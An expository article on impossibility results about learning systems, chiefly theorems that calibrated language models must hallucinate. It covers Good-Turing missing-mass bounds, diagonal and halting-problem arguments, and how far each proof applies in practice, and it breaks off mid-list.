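# When Theoretical Impossibility Results About Learning Systems Matter in Practice

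## What an impossibility proof about a learning system establishes

An impossibility result is a proof that no system of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Computer science has had such proofs since 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The term also covers lower bounds, which are proofs that an error rate or resource use cannot fall below some value. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) counts more than a hundred results of both kinds in the study of many processors working jointly. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts theorems about artificial intelligence by mechanism: deduction, induction, indistinguishability (two situations look the same to the system), trade-offs and intractability (the answer exists but takes too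 long to compute).

Some of these theorems concern properties that developers would like to promise, such as that a language model will not present falsehoods as fact. Yet Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that rates of such falsehoods have dropped substantially since the early models. A researcher judging whether developers can achieve a safety property therefore has to weigh the impossibility proof against measured progress. How much the proof should count depends in large part on what it establishes, which is often narrower than its title suggests.

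### How a learner turns data into predictions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate supervised learning with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible kinds of bowl. The task is to predict which kinds taste good. A learning algorithm takes a sample of bowls, each labeled as tasting good or not, and returns a rule that predicts the taste of all eight kinds.

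Suppose the sample contains six of the bowls. All four ways of labeling the other two fit the sample perfectly, so the sample gives no reason to choose one over another. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favor some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that many standard algorithms take this bias as a second input alongside the data, in the form of a hypothesis class, which is the set of candidate rules from which the learner chooses. "Only temperature matters" is a hypothesis class with four rules (all tasty, none tasty, hot ones tasty, cold ones tasty). If this class contains the correct rule, the labels of one hot bowl and one cold bowl determine the labels of all eight.

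The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a hypothesis class is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The temperature class has VC dimension 2, because its rules can give a hot bowl and a cold bowl any pair of verdicts but must give two hot bowls the same verdict. The class of all 256 possible rules has VC dimension 8, and a learner that allows all of them learns nothing about one bowl from tasting the others. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

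A language model learns from text. In pretraining it learns to predict the next word across a very large corpus, and so comes to assign a probability to any continuation of a sentence. Post-training is the later stage that shapes how the model answers, often with fewer hallucinations as one of the goals. (A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact.)

Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy. She could announce the yearly average chance of rain every morning, which would not help anyone decide whether to take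 an umbrella.

The last term, "computable", comes from Turing's work. A function is computable if some program always finishes and gives the function's value for every input. Addition is computable, but no program can determine whether any given program will stop. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that every language model with a fixed answer to each prompt is computable, whatever its architecture or training data. A theorem about computable functions can therefore apply to all such models, including those that nobody has built yet.

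### A small proof, taken apart

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contains a miniature impossibility result. Imagine an image system that learns from millions of pet photographs, each with the pet's birthday as its label, and must then name the birthday of a new pet from its picture. Assume that all 365 days are equally likely and that a photograph carries no information about the date. Let g be any rule that turns a photograph into a date. The probability that g is right is the sum, over all days d, of

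P(g names d) × P(the birthday is d) = P(g names d) × 1/365.

Since g always outputs a day, the first factors add up to 1, and the total is 1/365. A rule that outputs "September 10" for every picture does as well as the largest neural network. Each gets about 27 of 10,000 pets right. More training photographs don't improve accuracy, because one pet's birthday carries no information about another's.

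Lynch describes how, in the 1970s, computer scientists had published a string of algorithms for sharing a resource between processors, each for a slightly different problem, without a formal model of what they were doing. Two researchers who wanted to prove even a very simple impossibility had to write one. It needed a careful description of the correctness conditions and another of the allowable implementations. For a learning system the list is a little longer, and the pet proof has an entry for each item:

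1. The class of systems covered: every rule from photographs to dates, computable or not.
2. The data they get: dated photographs of other pets, and an undated one of this pet.
3. The requirement: name the right date for each pet.
4. The order of "for every" and "there exists": for every rule, there exist pets that it gets wrong. No single pet defeats every rule, since "September 10" is correct for the pets born that day.
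5. The size of the failure: 364 errors in 365 answers, on average.

If the system can ask the owner, item 2 changes and the limit disappears. If the system may decline to answer, item 3 changes, and it can go through all 10,000 pets without a false statement by declining every time, though it then gives no correct dates. Each change is a relaxation, the weakening of one assumption or requirement so that the conclusion no longer follows. A relaxation does not refute the proof, which remains true of the systems it covers, but a system that can ask the owner is no longer one of them.

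Scoring also affects whether a model should guess. If a test counts only right answers, as OpenAI observes, guessing a birthday scores better on average than not answering, because the guess has a 1/365 chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of the points a right answer earns, not answering scores better on average.

### Which systems, and what they must do

The class of systems an impossibility proof covers can be very narrow. Kalai and colleagues consider trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model receives two prompts equally often, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Because the model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, it answers "her mind" with the same probability p for each prompt.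 It therefore errs at least 1 − p of the time on the first prompt and at least p of the time on the second, for an average of at least one half. No amount of training data can bring the error rate below that. The limit does not apply to models that can read back to the start of the sentence, and building such models was the remedy.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) is at the other extreme. Its theorem covers every computable model, whatever its size and however many correct examples it is trained on, as long as the number is finite. But the paper's standard for not hallucinating is severe. A "ground truth function" fixes exactly one correct output for every possible string of text, and a model hallucinates unless, at some stage of its training, it reproduces that function on every string. "I don't know" counts as an error wherever the ground truth is something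 else.

A proof that language models must err has to assume some property that rules out models that never do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) assumes calibration, which these two models lack, and derives from it a minimum rate of hallucination on facts that follow no pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to models that aren't calibrated.

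### "For every" and "there exists"

"There is a question that every model gets wrong" is a far stronger statement than "for every model there is a question it gets wrong". Suppose model A errs only about geography and model B only about chemistry. Each model gets some questions wrong, but they never both get the same question wrong, so an operator who sends geography to B and chemistry to A sees no errors. The stronger statement is never true of the class of all programs, because for any question with a right answer, some trivial program prints that answer. It can be true only of a restricted class. For instance, models that can output at most a hundred words all fail on a question whose answer needs two hundred.

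In theorems about language models, the ground truth can also vary. Xu and colleagues prove that for every computable model, one can construct a ground truth on which it errs. They also prove that a single ground truth can make every model in a family err, provided that a program can list the models one after another. This ground truth differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on down the list. It is itself computable, so a program outside the list answers every question correctly.

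Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which all computable models fail on a single ground truth. Their result requires a stranger world, where no program could always give acceptable answers. Xu and colleagues argue that their own result carries over to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. This does not follow, because the theorem shows only that a given model fails in some world, which may not be the actual one.

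### How often the failure occurs

An existence result shows that a system fails on some input, but a rate result is needed to show how often it fails. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is an existence result, even in their stronger version, where each model fails on infinitely many inputs. A model that fails on every prompt longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many prompts, but may never receive one in use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a theorem of the same kind and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow from the theorem. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero while the set of failures remains infinite.

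The pet proof and the bound of Kalai and Vempala both give rates, which depend on a distribution of inputs. A proof can instead concern the worst case, the input or world that is hardest for the system, however rare it is. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives an example in which the two differ widely. A computer keeps recently used blocks of data in a small fast memory, the cache, and a policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. For every deterministic policy, including discarding the least recently used block, there is a sequence of requests on which it misses every time. Real sequences are repetitive. If any run of w requests touches at most about √w different blocks, then a cache of 10,000 blocks that discards the least recently used one misses at most 1% of the time.

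The worst-case figure assumes that an adversary picks the input after seeing the algorithm. Roughgarden calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it rather paranoid outside cryptography. Averages have a different weakness, because someone has to choose the distribution and a method can end up fitted to that choice. The no-free-lunch theorems, for example, use a distribution that gives every logically possible world equal weight.

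### Proofs that rest on a conjecture

The proofs above are unconditional, in that their conclusions follow from the definitions and the assumptions about data alone. Many results about computation time are conditional. They show that a fast method for problem B would yield a fast method for problem A, and then assume, without proof, that A has no fast method.

One such belief concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. For decades nobody could improve on n² steps by more than a marginal factor, and researchers derived the hardness of many other problems from the conjecture that nobody ever would. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps, the original form of which was discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. The saving is tiny,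 but it removes the basis for the lower bounds that relied on the conjecture. The new method also uses the old hardness arguments, because a proof that a fast algorithm for problem B would give one for problem A becomes a way to solve A quickly once somebody finds a fast algorithm for B. Unconditional lower bounds on 3SUM still hold for certain restricted kinds of algorithm, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that their algorithm is not of those kinds.

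### Three views of the same theorems

Researchers can accept this mathematics and still disagree about what to do with it. Some think the proved limits are permanent, as Xu and colleagues say in their title, and that developers should plan around failures that no future model will remove. Others think the limits are real but rarely matter in practice, and Suzuki and colleagues blame troublesome hallucinations on data and algorithms instead. Still others use a proof to find out which requirement to give up. OpenAI, for example, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

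## The proof that calibrated language models state false facts

The three views differ over one theorem in particular. For certain kinds of fact, it sets a minimum on the share of false statements that a language model produces after pretraining. Anyone with the training data can estimate that minimum by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the data. Kalai and Vempala proved the original version for a model that generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it in *Nature* in 2026 to models that respond to questions and may decline to answer.

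### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the counting method at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next item from a source has not yet appeared in the sample.

Suppose a corpus consists of ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Three are about Ada, two about Boris, two about Chen, and one each about Dina, Emeka and Farah. How likely is an eleventh sentence from the same source to be about someone new?

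If we hide one of the ten sentences, the other nine still mention the same person when it is about Ada, Boris or Chen, but not when it is about Dina, Emeka or Farah. So in three cases out of ten, the hidden sentence is about somebody new. An eleventh sentence would relate to the first ten in roughly the same way, so the chance that it is about somebody new is also about 3/10. In general, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples. This fraction is the singleton rate, which the 2024 paper calls the monofact rate.

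The estimate can be computed without knowing who is missing or how many people there are, and it works for any source whose examples are independent. It is very rough with ten sentences. For larger samples, Kalai and colleagues state in their supplement of proofs that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate lies within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true missing mass, where N is the number of examples. For a million examples and 99% confidence (γ = 0.01), this margin is 0.6 percentage points.

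### A world of facts and falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that predicts text well should treat this as an ordinary sentence and offer "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same predictor generates sentences like this on its own, nearly all of them will be false, because nothing in its training data establishes who ate what. Pretraining optimizes prediction, which is a different goal from generating true statements.

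The paper assumes a large but finite set of possible statements, some true and some false. A source produces documents that each contain at most one of these statements, never a false one, and every true statement has some chance of appearing. The learner receives n independent documents and returns a model, which is a probability distribution over what to generate. False statements greatly outnumber true ones, just as for every lunch somebody ate, there are many they didn't. These assumptions are more favorable to the model than real life, where corpora contain errors and facts change.

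The proof depends mainly on regularity, the assumption that, given the training data, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Under this assumption, no learner can tell which of the statements it has not seen are true.

Real lunches violate regularity a little. If Alexa had tuna at Salumeria, that rules out every other lunch she might have had that day. The paper allows for this with a parameter r, which limits how much more likely an unseen statement can be than the average unseen statement, and its error terms grow in proportion to r. People who eat the same lunch every day are a bigger problem, because their habits make r so large that the bound becomes useless. The bound should fail in this case, since a model could learn the habit and describe tomorrow's lunch correctly.

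Calibration also needs a definition that suits generated text. Older trigram models are calibrated word by word, yet they mostly produce gibberish, which is neither true nor false. The 2024 paper therefore defines calibration over whole statements. It groups statements to which the model gives the same probability and replaces the source's probabilities within each group with their average. The model is calibrated if its own probabilities equal these averages.

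Suppose the source mentions Ada's birthday 30% of the time and Dina's 10%. A model that gives each of them 20% is calibrated on this pair because 20% is the average, but a model that gives each 30% is not. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move so that statements with equal model probability each get their average source probability. Since exact ties are rare, in practice the paper puts statements with similar probabilities into the same bin.

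A perfect copy of the source is calibrated under this definition. So is a model that gives every possible statement the same tiny probability, although almost everything it generates is false. The definition also does not concern the confidence a chatbot reports when asked how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error in its reported confidence, if it reported 0% each time.

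### The bound and the steps behind it

For a regular world, the simplest form of the 2024 result is that, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. For facts such as what someone ate for lunch, the ratio of true to false statements is extremely small, and 7/√n is below one percentage point once n exceeds 490,000. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is therefore roughly the singleton rate. If half of all posts about lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model's statements about lunch should be false about half the time.

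The argument runs as follows.

1. Imagine that the training data, and hence the model, are already fixed, and that chance only now decides which of the unseen statements are true. This changes none of the probabilities, because the model depends on the world only through the training data.
2. By the Good-Turing estimate, the source devotes a share of its output close to the singleton rate to statements that the training data lack.
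3. A calibrated model must devote nearly the same share of its output to them. Averaging within groups could shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones that share their group, but seen statements are so few in comparison that the expected shift is at most the ratio of true statements to unseen ones.
4. Regularity makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true, and that likelihood is at most the same small ratio. However the model distributes its probability among unseen statements, hardly any of it is expected to fall on true ones.
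5. The rest falls on false statements. A model that isn't calibrated can move probability away from unseen statements, but only by as much as its miscalibration, so the proof subtracts that amount.

Steps 3 and 4 each lose a tiny amount on average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns these averages into a guarantee with 99% confidence but introduces the factor of 300.

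Equivalently, the hallucination rate plus the miscalibration must be at least about the singleton rate. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, so its miscalibration must be at least about the singleton rate.

The 2024 paper also describes a calibrated model that reaches the minimum, so no proof could raise it much further. This model memorizes the corpus and would be a terrible language model. Trained on the ten birthday sentences, it would state one of the six birthdays it has seen 70% of the time, each equally often, and a random statement it hasn't seen the other 30%. Its hallucination rate is therefore at most 30%, which is the singleton rate.

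Collecting more text does not necessarily help. In many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, and language model developers also remove duplicates from their training text.

### From stating facts to checking them

The *Nature* article reaches a similar minimum by another route, which also explains errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or invalid. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Half of its test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which the corpus contains them, and half of errors picked evenly at random. Their Theorem 1 is

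error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often the corpus contains them.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see by considering each side of the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. The model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the classifier rejects everything, so its mistakes are valid statements. The model rarely generates these, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. But a calibrated model must generate statements below the threshold as often as they appear in the corpus, so the rest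 of what it generates there must be false.

Suppose a person's birthday is absent from the corpus and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct one, and gets half of its test wrong. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 = 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

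The theorem also applies when the model itself is the source of the errors. A model that reads text in chunks of several letters has trouble judging whether "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is valid, so it will make such mistakes when it generates text. A good model can learn the patterns that spelling follows, so its misclassification rate is low and the theorem permits a low error rate.

### Why pretraining favors calibration

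The proof matters little unless language models tend to be calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they do. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts x in the corpus, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x.

Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the corpus but only 60% of the model's output. Multiply the model's probabilities for those statements by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so increasing s slightly lowers the cross-entropy. The size of this slope is always δ. A model with δ above zero is therefore not at a minimum, and training should close the gap if the model is flexible enough to make this simple correction.

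This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. Someone with access to the model can easily check it by comparing how many training samples lie above the threshold with how many of the model's own samples do.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which looks at the meaning of answers instead of their wording. They asked a model each question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

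Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration much as the *Nature* paper does, by arguing that a miscalibrated model has missed an easy way to reduce its loss. But a model writes one word at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, before the answer exists. The explanation therefore works only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this explanation, but it correctly predicts that calibration fails when a model reasons at length before it answers.

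Post-training with reinforcement learning, which turns a base model into an assistant, also made models miscalibrated in their tests. Their measure of calibration differs from both δ and the 2024 definition, which Kalai and Vempala concede is intractable to compute for many models. Even so, the theorem's main premise looks realistic for base models that answer directly, but doubtful for the assistants that most people use.

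### The minimum for birthdays

Theorem 2 extends the reduction to models that answer prompts, and Theorem 3 applies it to arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a question about somebody's birthday, has one correct answer, which a random draw picks from a list independently of all other prompts. The corpus contains correct answers and instances of "I don't know", in proportions that may differ from prompt to prompt. Declining to answer never counts as an error. A singleton is a prompt that the corpus answers exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

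error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.

The proof uses the same device as the 2024 paper. If the corpus never answers a prompt, the trained model is independent of the correct answer, so we can treat that answer as if it were drawn after training. On such prompts, the classifier is therefore wrong half the time on average, whether it accepts or rejects a given date. Doubling one half gives 1, so the model's overall error rate is close to the missing mass.

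The formula agrees with the general version that Kalai and colleagues derive in the supplement, where the sampling term is 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N for a failure probability of γ. At γ = 0.01 this equals (34.2 + 6 ln N)/√N, and the article rounds 34.2 up to 35. The numerator in 2/|E| is 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

For birthdays, |E| is 364, so 2/|E| is 0.55 percentage points. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, the bound depends on the size of the corpus in this way:

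| Training examples | Deduction for sampling, in percentage points | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

The bound first rises above zero at around 330,000 examples. At 10,000 examples it rules out no error rate, but this doesn't imply that a model trained on so little text would be accurate. Most of the 90 points is slack in the proof, since the supplement guarantees that the singleton rate estimates the missing mass to within 11 points at that size. At 100 million examples, little slack remains. Theorem 3 also describes an efficient method that yields a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed for a calibrated model is between 18% and 20.1%.

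The older formula gives no useful bound for birthdays, even assuming perfect regularity. Each true birthday statement has only 364 false alternatives, so the formula's third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which is more than the singleton rate for any amount of data. The *Nature* version gives a better bound because it assumes that different people's birthdays are independent, which allows a sharper estimate than Markov's inequality.

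The proof still applies if developers add "I don't know" to the training data. Suppose that, for people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen, 60% of the corpus's responses to birthday questions are dates and 40% are "I don't know". A calibrated model copies these proportions, so it names a date 60% of the time, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. To make fewer errors, it has to say "I don't know" more than 40% of the time, which makes it miscalibrated.

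The 20% in this example is a share of prompts that follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. But users who ask mostly about Einstein and other celebrities, whose birthdays the corpus repeats many times, will get invented dates at a rate below the bound.

### Capitals, arithmetic and citations

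The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern and that the corpus often mentions just once. Besides birthdays and lunches, these include dates of death that appear in a single obituary and details in the minutes of town meetings. The 2024 paper shows that one can compute a separate bound for each kind of fact, using the singleton rate for that kind.

Capitals of countries are also arbitrary, since nothing about Australia implies that its capital is Canberra. But every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is zero, the bound is at or below zero, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

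The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, for another reason. Hardly any text states that 17 is less than 252,395, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still state this correctly. The regularity assumption fails completely because such a model can easily tell true inequalities from false ones, even if it has never seen them. Models do make arithmetic mistakes, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why they must.

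Made-up references to published works were a notorious early form of hallucination, and in 2023 lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. The theorem does not seem to explain these errors, because a published work usually appears in many places, including its author's website and CV, library indexes and the reference lists of later works. The singleton rate and the bound should therefore both be low. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, letting the model consult a database would help even if developers built the database from the training data alone.

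The theorem also sets no lower bound on mistakes in summarizing or translating a document the user supplies. In principle, a system can check its output against the document and discard whatever doesn't match.

Even a correct lower bound on hallucination leaves many hallucinations unexplained, including some of the most damaging ones. A high rate of false citations is not evidence that developers have reached a mathematical limit.

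### What happens without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that building an uncalibrated model is not enough to escape the bound, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration. They keep the 2024 paper's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop calibration. Instead they consider the model's innovation rate, which is how often it produces statements absent from its training data.

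Suppose at most K statements are true, and the corpus lacks U possible statements. Any particular unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U. If a model can produce even one unseen statement, its hallucination rate is above zero with probability at least 1 − K/U.

This existence result is weak by itself. Most language models give every string some positive probability, so every one of them has a hallucination rate above zero, and Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that such a rate may be negligible. The more useful result is about rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the chance that the guarantee fails,

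hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, one can be 99% sure that at least 90% of a model's new statements are false. The formula does not include the size of the corpus.

If a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, a calibrated model spreads its guesses over the year. A badly miscalibrated model that always answered "January 1" would be wrong just as often. Giving up calibration reduces false statements only if the model produces fewer new statements, by declining to answer or by repeating statements from the corpus.

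Das and Srivastava also trained small models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They generated new texts and had four large language models judge whether each could be a review. They also judged about 900 of the texts themselves. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak support, because such models produce a lot of nonsense, and a text can pass as a review without being true.

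The result relies on the strong regularity assumption, which makes any new statement almost certainly false, so a model could never make a discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) notes this and loosens the assumption. It adds a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle, each true with a probability between α and β. Among the frontier statements that a model generates, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per falsehood on average.

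In their experiments, models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would have a given effect. The researchers varied the singleton rate of the training data and scored the models on results published after that data ended. More singletons consistently led to more discoveries. The same missing mass that forces a model to invent birthdays can therefore also allow it to discover new materials, if the data contain clues about which new statements are true. For such subjects, both the 2024 bound and the innovation result overstate how much of a model's new output must be false.

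### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The researchers who proved these theorems have interpreted them in ways that seem to conflict. According to the 2024 paper, its result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". In OpenAI's September 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. But in *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a November 2026 article from Georgia Tech, Santosh Vempala, who coauthored both theorems, says, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset."

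The 2024 statement is correct because the theorem assumes calibration, which developers can give up. The paper notes that post-training was already reducing hallucinations while making models less calibrated.

OpenAI's statement is true if a model may decline to answer more often than refusals occur in its training data. That condition is enough for the literal statement, but a useful model also needs some way of telling which answers are unreliable. According to the summary, this can be easier than knowing the answers: a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answers are. In several studies cited in the 2024 paper, researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state or from its replies to follow-up questions, so unreliable answers can be identified to some degree.

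Vempala's statement is true of calibrated models with finite training data, as long as the subject includes arbitrary facts that the data leave out. He adds that such a model may "have to guess" some answers, which assumes that it must answer. These are essentially the conditions of the theorem, so his sentence agrees with the 2024 paper if one reads everything after "because" as a condition. It is less certain to hold for the assistants now in use, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training tends to break calibration. When those systems make up a birthday, the bound may not be the reason. The *Nature* article gives a separate explanation for them, which is that the usual benchmarks reward guessing.

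## The view that proved limits are permanent

A language model can escape the bound on invented birthdays by declining to answer more often than is typical in its training data. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is much broader because it covers every computable model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes from the same theorem that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". People who hold this view think such a theorem limits what developers may promise, no matter how much models improve.

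### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues adapt a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has five steps.

1. List the models. All current language models answer within a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the prompt. A program can list every possible model of this kind by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit and cutting it off when its time is up.
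2. Give each model a row for every stage of its training: untrained, after one example, after two, and so on. A zigzag through models and stages puts all these rows in a single list.
3. List the questions, meaning all finite texts, from the shortest up.
4. Write down each row's answer to each question.
5. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than row 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than row 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal.

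Here is the corner of such a table, with numbers as answers and the diagonal in bold:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **4** | 6 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 5 | **7** | 3 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 8 | **2** |
| Truth that defeats each row at least once | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Truth that defeats each row infinitely often | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first version of the truth adds 1 to each number on the diagonal. Row 3 answers questions 1 and 2 correctly but gets question 3 wrong. In the second version, the correct answer to question k is one more than the largest answer to it in rows 1 to k. Row 1 is wrong about every question, and row 1,000 is wrong about every question from the thousandth on. So every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong, at every stage of its training.

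The zigzag keeps the definition from being circular. A model's answers depend on its training examples, which come from the truth that those answers help to define. But the model in row k has seen at most the first k − 1 questions, and the construction fixes their correct answers before it reaches question k.

The truth is itself computable, since anyone can find the correct answer to question k by running the first k rows. So no program can list all the programs that always finish, because the list would have to include the truth, which would then differ from itself. To cover an arbitrary computable model, Xu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to a list of only that model's training stages.

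### Why more data and computing power do not help

Experiments can test only existing models, on inputs that somebody thinks to try, whereas the list includes models that nobody has built. A larger network has its own row, and so does a group of models that vote on an answer. More training data only moves a model to one of its later rows. A model also stays on the list when it is asked to reason step by step or check its own work. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends this to a second model that corrects the first, because the theorem applies to the second model too.

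Engineers can also use the proof to decide which goals to abandon. According to the survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the proof changes the objective from complete elimination of hallucinations to "robust reduction and effective management". An engineer who accepts this will stop looking for a training method that removes every error and will instead work on catching errors and limiting the damage.

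Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that consult databases or search engines, because these supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. But a model with a fixed database is still just a program, so the theorem still applies to it. The theorem doesn't cover a model with a source that keeps supplying correct answers to new questions, such as a person who goes and checks.

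Knowing in advance what to expect also helps. Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list all the candidate truths, some model can learn whichever one is correct, without error, from finitely many examples. The limit therefore applies to a model that must handle every computable truth, which is what they mean by a general problem solver.

They also name tasks that are beyond polynomial-time models, such as writing out every string of n letters that uses only a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so any polynomial-time model must fail once n is large enough. In their tests, two versions of GPT-4 succeeded up to n = 6 and failed at n = 7. But the answer for n = 7 is only 128 strings, or 896 letters, far less than these models could write, so the theorem can't explain the failure. They also told the models in the prompt not to answer with a script, although a script of a few lines would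 print all 128 strings.

### Arguments from the halting problem

The diagonal proof feels artificial because the truth in it exists only to contradict the models on the list. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) instead uses a truth that nobody designed for the purpose, namely whether a given program eventually stops. If a model answered this wrongly for only finitely many programs, someone could correct those cases with a table, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So every model that must answer is wrong about infinitely many programs. This is a better argument for permanence because these questions exist in the actual world and the proof uses the same truth for every model. But it gives no reason to think anyone would ask about the programs a model gets wrong.

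Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, draw a far broader conclusion from the halting problem. They divide a model's work into stages, from collecting training data to checking facts, and argue that each has a non-zero probability of producing what they call structural hallucinations. They extend the claim to techniques "yet undiscovered".

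1. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can simulate any program. So no program can determine, for every model and prompt, whether the model will ever stop writing.
2. A model therefore can't know in advance how long its answer will be or what it will contain.
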